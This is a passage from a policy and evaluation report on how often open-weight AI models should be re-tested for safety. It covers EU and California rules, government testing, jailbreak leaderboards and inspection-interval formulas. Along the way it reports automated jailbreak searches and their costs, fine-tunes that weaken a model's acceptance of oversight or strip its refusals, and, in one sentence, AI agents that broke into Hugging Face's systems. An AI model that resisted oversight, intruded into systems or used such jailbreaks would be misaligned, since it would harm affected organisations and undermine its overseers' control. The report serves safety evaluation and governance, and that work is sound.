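The combined score alone would not have revealed the damage. In a preliminary run with 47 questions on seven dispositions, fine-tuning Qwen on only harmful advice changed the combined score by just −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. The largest of seven drops is likely to be partly luck, so Kaplan wrote new questions and measured again. This time the drop was 12 points (interval 8 to 17). The score for willingness to accept oversight had also seemed to fall by about 16 points in the preliminary run, but the new questions did not clearly confirm that drop with reasoning on.

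Kaplan also separates "no change detected" from "no large change". For each result with no detected change, Kaplan reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice, with reasoning on, scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the same model trained on correct advice. The interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the range is 2.9 points in either direction. A tester who cares only about changes of 5 points or more could call that stable. Llama trained on correct advice scored a similar 2.2 points below the original model, but the interval ran from −8.6 to +4.2, so a fairly serious decline is still possible.

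Even the tighter bound leaves out differences between servers. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points when the same model ran on different servers, and the two models compared here also ran on different servers. The bound also applies only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the model trained on 75% harmful advice scored 30 points below its counterpart. A host that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore expose a change that a careful test had seemed to rule out, so re-testers should test both settings. Kaplan's evidence comes from two small models with deliberately harmful training, and nobody yet knows whether reasoning masks changes this large in larger models.

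### Whether newer versions are safer

All of these difficulties come up when researchers compare successive versions of a model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma. Mitra ran an automated search for attacks on each model three times with different seeds, keeping the best attack of each type. An attack counted as successful only if an AI grader judged that the model had not refused and that its answer was harmful. Mitra also recorded the share of attacks that the model did not refuse, whether or not the answer was harmful, and tested 400 plain harmful requests without any search.

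| Model | Attack success rate | Not refused | Success on plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 33.9% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 did worst on every measure, and each of its three runs had a higher success rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and in two of them every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so the *p*-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. The paper's first version reported *p*-values of about 0.03, which Mitra later traced to a software error. The plain requests provide stronger statistical evidence if they count as independent, because the rise from 5.2% to 11.3% is then about three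 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

The grader's reliability is a bigger worry, because a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels it checked in a sample. The generations also differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, so the study cannot show why Gemma 3 did worse.

The choice of measure did not change the ranking, but it did change how well attacks found on one generation appeared to work on another. Attacks found on the other models avoided a refusal from Gemma 3 in 44–46% of cases but produced harmful answers in only 4.5–6.7%. A fixed set of old attacks would therefore make a new generation look much safer than a fresh search would.

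Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, studied security flaws that models put into ordinary code by accident. They gave 32 models from seven families 119 programming tasks and collected 100 programs per task from each model, or 380,800 in all. They separately tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack. The functionality-security gap is the rate at which a model produces working code minus the rate at which it produces code that both works and is secure.

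The gap depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose all 100 programs for a task work but only five are secure. With one attempt, the gap is 95 points. With 50 attempts drawn from the 100, the chance of getting at least one secure program is about 97%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. The researchers report both gaps. The table shows the change in the gap, in percentage points, from the oldest of three versions of each family's main models. A minus sign means a narrower gap, and an asterisk marks a *p*-value below 0.05.

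| Family | Middle version, 1 attempt | Middle version, 50 attempts | Newest version, 1 attempt | Newest version, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −6.5* | −11.4* | −2.7 | −10.7* |
| OpenAI | −20.5* | −18.1* | −17.5* | −14.8* |
| Qwen | +0.5 | +7.4* | −5.0* | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 | −11.4* | −9.4* | −16.0* |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | +4.2* | −4.6* | −7.7* |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | +3.6* | −3.7* | not significant |
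| MiniMax | +1.0 | −0.2 | −5.6* | −8.5* |

Google's newest model shows no clear improvement over its oldest with one attempt, but a large improvement with 50. The middle versions of the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models have wider gaps than their predecessors only with 50 attempts. One attempt is closer to how a developer uses a coding model, while 50 attempts test whether the model can produce a secure program at all. For harmful requests, the rate over many attempts often matters more because an attacker can keep trying.

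The table contains 28 comparisons, and the researchers applied the 5% threshold to each. A Bonferroni correction lowers that threshold to about 0.0018. None of the three widenings meets it (*p* = 0.005, 0.028 and 0.016), but the narrowing does for the newest OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax models with 50 attempts. Even allowing for how strict the correction is, the evidence that the overall gap widened in those middle versions is weak.

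The evidence for real setbacks is stronger for particular types of weakness. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 worst types. But some types were tested with only one or two tasks, so these results may not hold for other code. The test set is older than most of the models, and the researchers acknowledge that leakage into training data could have inflated the improvements, though it would not explain the setbacks.

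The newest model in every family did produce more code that was both working and secure than the oldest. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) found a similar trend in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, which tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Newer models broke medical ethics rules less often, with a correlation between release date and violation rate of −0.61 across all models and −0.46 among open-weight models. The improvement was less steady within some families, including Gemini and Qwen. A company moving to a newer checkpoint can therefore expect it to be safer on average, but it has to test both versions to find out whether the one it has chosen is safer.

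## Re-testing rules and practice today

The European Union has detailed rules on testing AI models after release. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A provider is whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market, and open-source models are not exempt from the extra duties.

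Providers can meet their duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers testing.

### What the Code asks for after release

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks, tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, adds protections and starts again. After that it runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The signatory chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk. It can define them by time, the number of users or the computing power and tools available to the model, among other things. The Code sets no minimum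 frequency for the lighter tests, but if they find a problem, the signatory must widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

Measure 3.5 adds monitoring after release and gives eleven example methods. The developer of an open-weight model can log requests only on its own service, but most of the other methods also work for downloaded copies. For example, the developer can watch code repositories and public forums for signs of misuse, pay people who report faults, and support outside research. The CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, presented usage analysis to signatories as a way to support monitoring.

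Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights provides the first but not necessarily the second, although outsiders can often make a version with few safeguards themselves at little cost.

The monitoring duty lasts until the developer retires the model from the market, an end point that is hard to apply to open weights. A developer might argue that it has retired a model by deleting the download page, even though other people still host copies. The Code does not address this case.

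### Grounds for a new assessment

Before release, each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop holding, which are validity conditions under another name.

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The table applies the Code's five examples of such grounds to a checkpoint that its developer has not changed.

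| Ground in the Code | How it could arise with the same weights |
|---|---|
| A condition listed in the report has come about | A new attack exceeds the success rate that the report assumed |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially | People run it with new tools or far more computing power |
| Its use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially | Companies start using a chat model to operate their networks |
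| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | Criminals use a comparable model in a major cyberattack |
| Test methods have improved materially, or events have undermined the old tests | A new way of eliciting capability doubles the scores of similar models |

All five can happen without any change to the file. For an update, Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to repeat the full risk assessment, except for any earlier parts that are still appropriate. If the signatory is deliberately changing the model, such as by issuing a new checkpoint, it must finish this work before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

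There is a calendar rule as well. A signatory must send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market, unless one of three exemptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and/or affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk identified.

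The third exemption depends on comparing the newer model with a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment, or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the signatory must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The newer model must score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences that add no material risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

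### Whether an untouched checkpoint escapes

If a signatory publishes a model's weights and doesn't modify them afterward, the obvious reading of the first exemption is that nothing has changed, so the signatory owes no report after six months or at any later point.

That reading goes too far even for the calendar rule, because the exemption mentions affordances as well as capabilities. In the Code, affordances and related sources of risk cover how a model is set up and the context in which it is available, including its access to tools, computing power, the number of users, interactions with other AI models and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. Several of these can change while the weights stay the same. In its grounds for an update, the Code also gives "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing power used to run the model) as examples of material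 change.

But if every new user or tool counted as a change, hardly any model would qualify for the exemption, and the drafters presumably meant it to cover some. The list also mixes affordances with "other systemic risk sources" without marking which is which. The Code's introductory text suggests a sensible middle position, under which signatories would consider, from the start, any software and computing power they can reasonably foresee people using with the model. If the first report already accounted for users attaching a web browser, then attaching one is not a change. It is harder to say the same of using much more computing power than the report accounted for.

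The three exemptions apply only to the six-monthly report, so a serious incident or a real advance in test methods can still require a new assessment of an unchanged checkpoint, even if the six-month rule does not. The Code also states explicitly that signatories should interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which counts against treating an unchanged checkpoint as permanently exempt from re-assessment.

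The duty still has gaps. The signatory is the first to judge whether an event has "materially" undermined its case, and nothing fixes how long a "reasonable" delay can be. If the original report already assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards, a new jailbreak may not undermine it at all. (That would be a good reason not to re-assess, since the earlier test already covered the worse case.)

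The Code also leaves unclear whether other people's fine-tunes count as versions of the original model. It says that "model" generally covers all versions that together create the risk, including widely used ones and advanced ones with few safeguards. A popular derivative with its refusals removed seems to fit that description, but the Code doesn't say whether it matters who made it. If such derivatives count, the developer of a popular open-weight model could rarely claim that nothing had changed.

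The calendar rule would miss many open-weight models anyway because developers replace them quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. If Z.ai had been a signatory, and GLM-5.3's release had meant that GLM-5.2 was no longer among Z.ai's most capable models, the six-month report on GLM-5.2 would never have fallen due, even though people would still have had copies of the model.

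Every signatory must review its safety framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, with no exemption for unchanged models. The review covers the company's procedures and can be completed without running any new tests.

### Who has signed, and what regulators can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French open-weight developer Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

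Companies that stay out of the Code are still bound by the AI Act if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU. They have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and persuade the Commission that their methods are adequate. They are not bound by the Code's specific timetable, so the six-month rule does not apply directly to the Chinese companies behind many of the leading open-weight models.

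The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, with fines if necessary, since 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, lists the AI Office's main powers as demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requiring corrective measures. The power to run evaluations would allow the Office to re-test a model without waiting for the developer. If the model's weights are open, the Office could do this without the developer's cooperation, because it could download the files itself.

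The known enforcement so far consists of questions to providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how recent safety incidents had changed their risk assessments. This is close to asking whether the companies had updated their reports for one of the reasons listed in the Code. However, both companies mainly offer closed models, and Uuk mentions no similar request about an open-weight model.

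Critics doubt that paperwork is enough. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check test results. Martino Lena objects that providers need not disclose, as decisions, their choices about when to stop testing. The Code partly addresses this, because signatories must record their key decisions and give the records to the AI Office on request. But they publish summaries of their Model Reports, and of updates to them, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, a limit that CSET also criticises. The public may therefore never learn whether a developer re-tested an old model.

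The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in certain regulated products, and simplified documentation for smaller companies. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built by the same provider as the underlying model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A developer that publishes a model and runs a chatbot on it would answer to one regulator for both. The delay for high-risk systems does not apply to the testing duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission began enforcing the following week.

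### When a fine-tuner becomes responsible

Most people who modify an open-weight model take on none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that this threshold is an indicative test for a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that other criteria apply when the computing figure for the original model is unavailable.

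A rough calculation shows how high the threshold is. Training compute is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Fine-tuning all the weights leaves *N* the same, so passing the threshold takes about a third as many tokens as the original training. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. The experiment that tried to restore missing biological knowledge to a filtered model used 300 million tokens, roughly 17,000 times fewer. Removing refusals usually takes fewer still.

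The threshold thus measures the effort behind a modification, though the danger depends on what the modification does. There is still a reasonable case for the threshold, because a rule that caught every fine-tune would put legal duties on thousands of students and small companies whose changes are harmless, and regulators could not check them all. The Commission presents the high threshold as a way to let developers build on existing models. Developers who cross it generally have to document only their own changes and new training data. If the result is a model with systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

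The law firm Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies with the law. The original developer may not know that the derivative exists, and the person who made it is not a provider. The Code's best answer is to require signatories to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks before release, which in effect means testing the worst plausible derivative once. Signatories must also choose protections that suit the way they distribute the model.

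The compute threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the developer later builds from the same large training run, including specialised fine-tunes, counts as part of the same model. The developer therefore has to assess any update that might undermine the original safety case before releasing it, even if the update used little computing power.

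(The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. They do show how the Commission intends to enforce it.)

### Modified models under California law

California's SB 53 relies instead on disclosure. As passed in 2025, it covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves it to large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

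The law does not require a new report on an unmodified checkpoint, however much attack methods improve. It also does not cover someone who fine-tunes a published model on a small budget, because that person uses far less computing power than the law's threshold. It could cover a company with a large training budget that heavily retrains an open-weight model.

The law makes a company's promises more important. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. If a company promises to re-test a model every six months, a missed test is easy to identify as a breach, but a promise to re-test "as appropriate" is much harder to enforce. This gives companies a reason to stay vague.

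### How often companies promise to test

Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The twelve include OpenAI and Meta, which have both released open-weight models, but no Chinese developer.

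The criteria include continuous monitoring, and Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should keep checking whether their protections work. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and that some weakened their commitments between versions without a clear explanation. The percentages need some caution because SaferAI scored what companies had written, not what they did, so a company that tests often but commits to little in writing could score low. SaferAI also used a standard that its own founder had helped to write.

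Some early frameworks set numerical triggers for re-testing. In May 2024 Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models each time their effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In October 2024 Anthropic promised a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures are examples of what developers have been willing to promise rather than current commitments. A trigger based on better elicitation could apply to a finished checkpoint, but the compute triggers could not.

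Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. Some clauses allow a company to go further because a competitor already has. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. These clauses are especially convenient for developers of open-weight models, who can nearly always point to another downloadable model.

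Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 when The Next Web reported on the model. It has since worked with Concordia AI on the risk-management framework for open-weight models. This is a real change, but such a framework does not in itself commit Z.ai to re-testing particular models on particular dates.

### Government testers and older models

Government testers have concentrated on new releases. CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models began in September 2025 with DeepSeek V3.1 and two older DeepSeek models. CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, 2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), and then GLM-5.2. It later published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) jointly with the British institute.

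| Model | Released | Report published | Main subject | Later appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | September 2025 | Capability, safeguards and censorship | Capability comparison with Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Capability and censorship | None as the main subject |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Capability | None as the main subject |
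| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Capability and safeguards | Cyber comparison with Kimi K3 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026; weights planned by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | Cyber capability | None as the main subject |

CAISI next assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. GLM-5.2 had remained Z.ai's newest model for only 37 days after CAISI's assessment of it. The list of publications from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, contains no report devoted to re-testing an earlier open-weight model.

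The speed of these tests is useful. The Kimi K3 report came out a week after the model became available and four days before the planned release of its weights, when Moonshot could still have delayed the release. But the report covered only a selection of cyber tests, and its authors called it preliminary. It did not measure how often Kimi K3 refused harmful requests in general, and noted only that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. Anyone re-testing those safeguards in a year would have very little to compare the result with.

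Older models do reappear as points of comparison. In the Kimi K3 report, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a benchmark of writing software exploits, against 32% for Kimi K3. In the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 and finished the whole attack once in ten tries. These figures add to what people know about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, but UK AISI and CAISI don't say whether they ran the model again or reused earlier runs, and they did not repeat CAISI's tests of its refusals.

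The closest thing to a re-test in the series measured censorship rather than whether models give dangerous help. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, it also reported results for DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528 on a larger set of questions about topics sensitive to the Chinese government. It cautioned that these scores were not directly comparable with those in its earlier report because the questions had changed. Separate scores for the original questions would have shown whether the old results still held.

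CAISI also has a statistical method for keeping older models in its comparisons. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> = σ(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − δ<sub>*j*</sub>)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, which lets it compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. It then converts capability to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, Opus would succeed about three times in four.

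This makes it easy to compare an old model with a new one, but the old model's results still reflect the tools and token budgets of the original runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a budget of one million weighted tokens on the main cyber benchmark, so its place on the scale may be too low. The method also depends on having enough tasks. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber capability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the estimate's margin of error was wider than for the other models.

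Testers also do not always choose the models that most people use. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss at the same age, and 10% as many as DeepSeek R1. Testers had a good reason to choose it, since it was the most capable Chinese model at the time. But re-testing a more popular model might have done more to protect users than testing Kimi K2 Thinking for the first time.

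### Two safety rankings

FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis both publish rankings that they keep up to date, which seem well suited to re-testing. FAR.AI's ranking, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, started in July 2026 with four closed models and no open-weight ones. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area tested. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one above $14,000.

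A price is a useful measure for re-testing because it can fall as attack tools improve, even when the model stays the same. FAR.AI promises to keep the ranking current "as new models ship" and to raise its standard as attacks and defences develop, but it doesn't promise to re-test older models when it raises the standard. If it doesn't re-test them, a model tested with the first version of the toolkit could look safer than a newer model tested with a stronger version.

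The ranking from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, is more relevant to open weights. The company introduced it on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The ranking combines five tests and rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model cannot come first by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, and tests closed models through their developers' services. Its scores for open-weight models therefore describe the weights themselves, as CAISI's do.

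The launch article preserves the results from launch day, and a separate page shows the latest ones, so re-testers have a baseline with a known date. Artificial Analysis would learn more, though, by running old models through each new version of the test than by repeating the same version. It plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions, but it does not commit in the launch article to testing old models on them. In early December 2026, both rankings were less than five months old, too new to show what their makers will do with models that are no longer in the news.

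## Choosing how often to re-test

Re-testing too often wastes money when a model's risks have not changed, but if tests are too far apart, people end up relying on results that are no longer true. The best interval depends on how fast the risks change, how much a test costs and how much harm an unnoticed change would do. For open-weight models, it also depends on how much anyone can do about a bad result.

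### Ad hoc, calendar-based and event-based schedules

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to time outside reviews of whether an AI company is following its own safety framework. Anyone re-testing a model has the same options.

Under an ad hoc schedule, someone orders a test whenever it suits them. This is the easiest way to start, because a small team can test when it has the staff and money. But there can be long gaps that nobody planned, and a company can wait until it expects a good result. Government testers occasionally re-test older open-weight models, mostly to compare them with new ones, and their schedule appears to be ad hoc.

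A calendar-based schedule fixes the test dates, such as every six months, so outsiders know when to expect a result and can ask why one is missing. But if a new attack comes out the day after a test, a six-month schedule leaves its effect on the model unmeasured for almost six months. Homewood and colleagues also warn that very frequent reviews wear staff out, and that people may behave differently around a date they know about. A downloaded model's weights are the same on every date, but a host could tighten its filters for the week of a test. Testers can prevent this by choosing dates at random. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists unannounced assessments as a separate option for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Outsiders can test open weights without an invitation, so all of their tests can be unannounced.

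Under an event-based schedule, evaluators re-test a model after a trigger, such as the publication of a new attack. This focuses testing on the times when the risk has probably changed, but it fails if nobody notices the event in time. Stelling and colleagues criticise one company's framework for tying tests to visible gains in capability, because by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be larger than the company's protections can handle. Incidents are an even later trigger, since the harm has already happened. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's internal agents on site in mid-2026, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

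Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for all but the least ambitious companies. That interval may suit a company's procedures, but developers often replace an open-weight model well before a year has passed.

### Matching the schedule to the speed of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines these approaches by setting a separate schedule for each thing an auditor checks. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year is enough. Training runs, releases and incidents can each prompt a separate review. The settings and behaviour of a hosted service can change at any moment, so software should monitor them continuously and raise alerts. The schedule also depends on how much damage a mistake would do, which varies greatly from one element to another.

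The file is the slowest-changing part of an open-weight checkpoint, and checking its hash takes seconds. Attack and training methods advance in jumps, so new advances are good triggers for re-testing. Automatic checks are well suited to a host's filters and numerical precision.

Brundage and colleagues also want a result to lapse when one of its validity conditions fails. After a material change, a model's certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed it. An expiry date could be a simpler substitute. There is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review, and Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting.

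A lapsed result means that nobody currently knows whether the model is safe, not that it has become unsafe. Someone choosing a model to download needs to see that difference, so a model's page should mark each safety result as current, under review or expired.

Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessment inside the leading AI companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Where this is not yet feasible, they accept periodic reviews, with follow-up after major events, as a stopgap. For open-weight models, this stopgap is probably the best permanent option, because an evaluator inside the developer's offices cannot see what happens on other people's machines.

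### A formula for the interval

Reliability engineers face a similar problem with standby equipment. A hospital's emergency generator can break without anyone noticing until the next inspection or power cut. *Inspection Policies*, a survey of mathematical models for such cases, starts with a simple one in which each inspection has a fixed cost, equipment fails at random, and a failure costs a fixed amount per unit of time until an inspection reveals it.

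To apply this to re-testing, let *c* be the cost of a test and *T* the time between tests, in years. Let λ be the number of relevant changes a year, meaning events that make the old result misleading, such as new attacks. Each change does harm worth *d* a year until someone finds it. Testing then costs *c*/*T* a year. A change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 on average, and the resulting harm is λ*dT*/2 a year. The total is

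yearly cost = *c*/*T* + λ*dT*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / (λ*d*))

In this invented example, a test costs $50,000, and four relevant changes arrive each year, each doing $400,000 of harm a year until it is found. The best interval between tests is √(100,000 / 1,600,000) = 0.25 years, or three months. Testing then costs $200,000 a year, and unnoticed changes do another $200,000 of harm. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval. Monthly tests would raise the yearly total from $400,000 to about $667,000, and yearly tests to $850,000.

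The formula works with rough estimates because it takes a square root. If the tester's estimate of λ is four times too high, the interval is half as long as it should be, but the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?* (Baker, 1990) gives an example in which a poorly chosen interval also makes little difference. A machine that earns $1,000 a day when it is running makes an average profit of $906 a day with inspections every 4.66 days, the best interval, and $894 with inspections every ten days.

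Because the best interval grows with the square root of a test's cost, cheaper tests are worth running more often. A $500 test that could catch the same changes as the $50,000 one would be worth running every nine days. Many cheap tests can catch some of those changes, though rarely all, so there is good reason to run a cheap test often and an expensive one occasionally.

Once Baker's machine has stopped, a second fault before the next inspection does no further harm, whereas the formula above adds up the harm from every change to a model. If the first change did all the damage a model could do, Baker's exact solution would lengthen the interval in the invented example from three months to about five. The right interval is probably somewhere between the two, because a second jailbreak adds little harm once the first has defeated a model's refusals, but a new way of improving the model's hacking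 skills adds harm of its own.

### When finding a problem averts only part of the harm

So far, the formula assumes that the harm stops when a tester finds the problem. That is roughly true of a closed model, whose developer can change it for everyone. With open weights, some copies will stay as they are. If finding a problem averts only a share *r* of the remaining harm, the tester should replace *d* with *rd*:

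*T* = √(2*c* / (λ*rd*))

The rest of the harm happens whether or not anyone tests, so it does not affect the choice of interval. In the invented example, if *r* is 0.25, the best interval doubles to six months.

As *r* approaches zero, the interval grows without limit, and at some point re-testing costs more than it saves. Suppose people will use the model for two years and the tester can afford one re-test, halfway through. By then, an average of four changes will have arrived, each with a year of harm still to come. The test saves 4 × $400,000 × *r*, or $1.6 million × *r*, which exceeds the test's $50,000 cost only if *r* is above about 3%.

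### What the formula leaves out

Nobody has good estimates of λ for open-weight models. The hourly tracking of hosted endpoints counted only changes by hosts, not new attacks or training methods. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax solution for when the probability of failure is unknown, which minimizes the worst-case expected cost.

The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. *Inspection Policies* describes a method for varying rates, which amounts to setting each interval using the current rate. If changes arrive four times as fast in the first months after release, when the most people are experimenting with the model, the tester should test twice as often then.

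Changes may also come in clusters. Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw in a widely used base model can cause failures in many applications at once. A fixed schedule works badly in this case because most tests fall in quiet periods, and a busy month gets no more tests than any other. Triggering tests when certain events occur helps, and the formula can be used to estimate the saving. Suppose triggers catch three of the four yearly changes immediately, and each leads to a narrow test costing $10,000. Scheduled tests then have to catch only one change a year, so the interval between them doubles to six months. The total yearly cost falls from $400,000 to $230,000. If each trigger led to a full $50,000 test, the total would be about $350,000, so most of the saving comes from testing only what the event has put in doubt.

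Tests can also miss changes, a problem that *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves in general form. If each test has an even chance of catching a change, independently of earlier tests, a change goes unnoticed for one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best interval in the example then falls from three months to about seven weeks. But the misses may not be independent. A test that contains no agent-hijacking attempts will miss a hijacking weakness every time, so the money would be better spent on a broader test than on repeating the same one more often.

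Rare catastrophes are the most serious omission. Suppose each undiscovered change also carries a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster that discovery would prevent. This adds $10 million to *d*, and the best interval drops to 18 days. That result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Averaging also treats a small chance of an irreversible disaster as equivalent to a steady stream of minor losses, an equivalence many people would reject.

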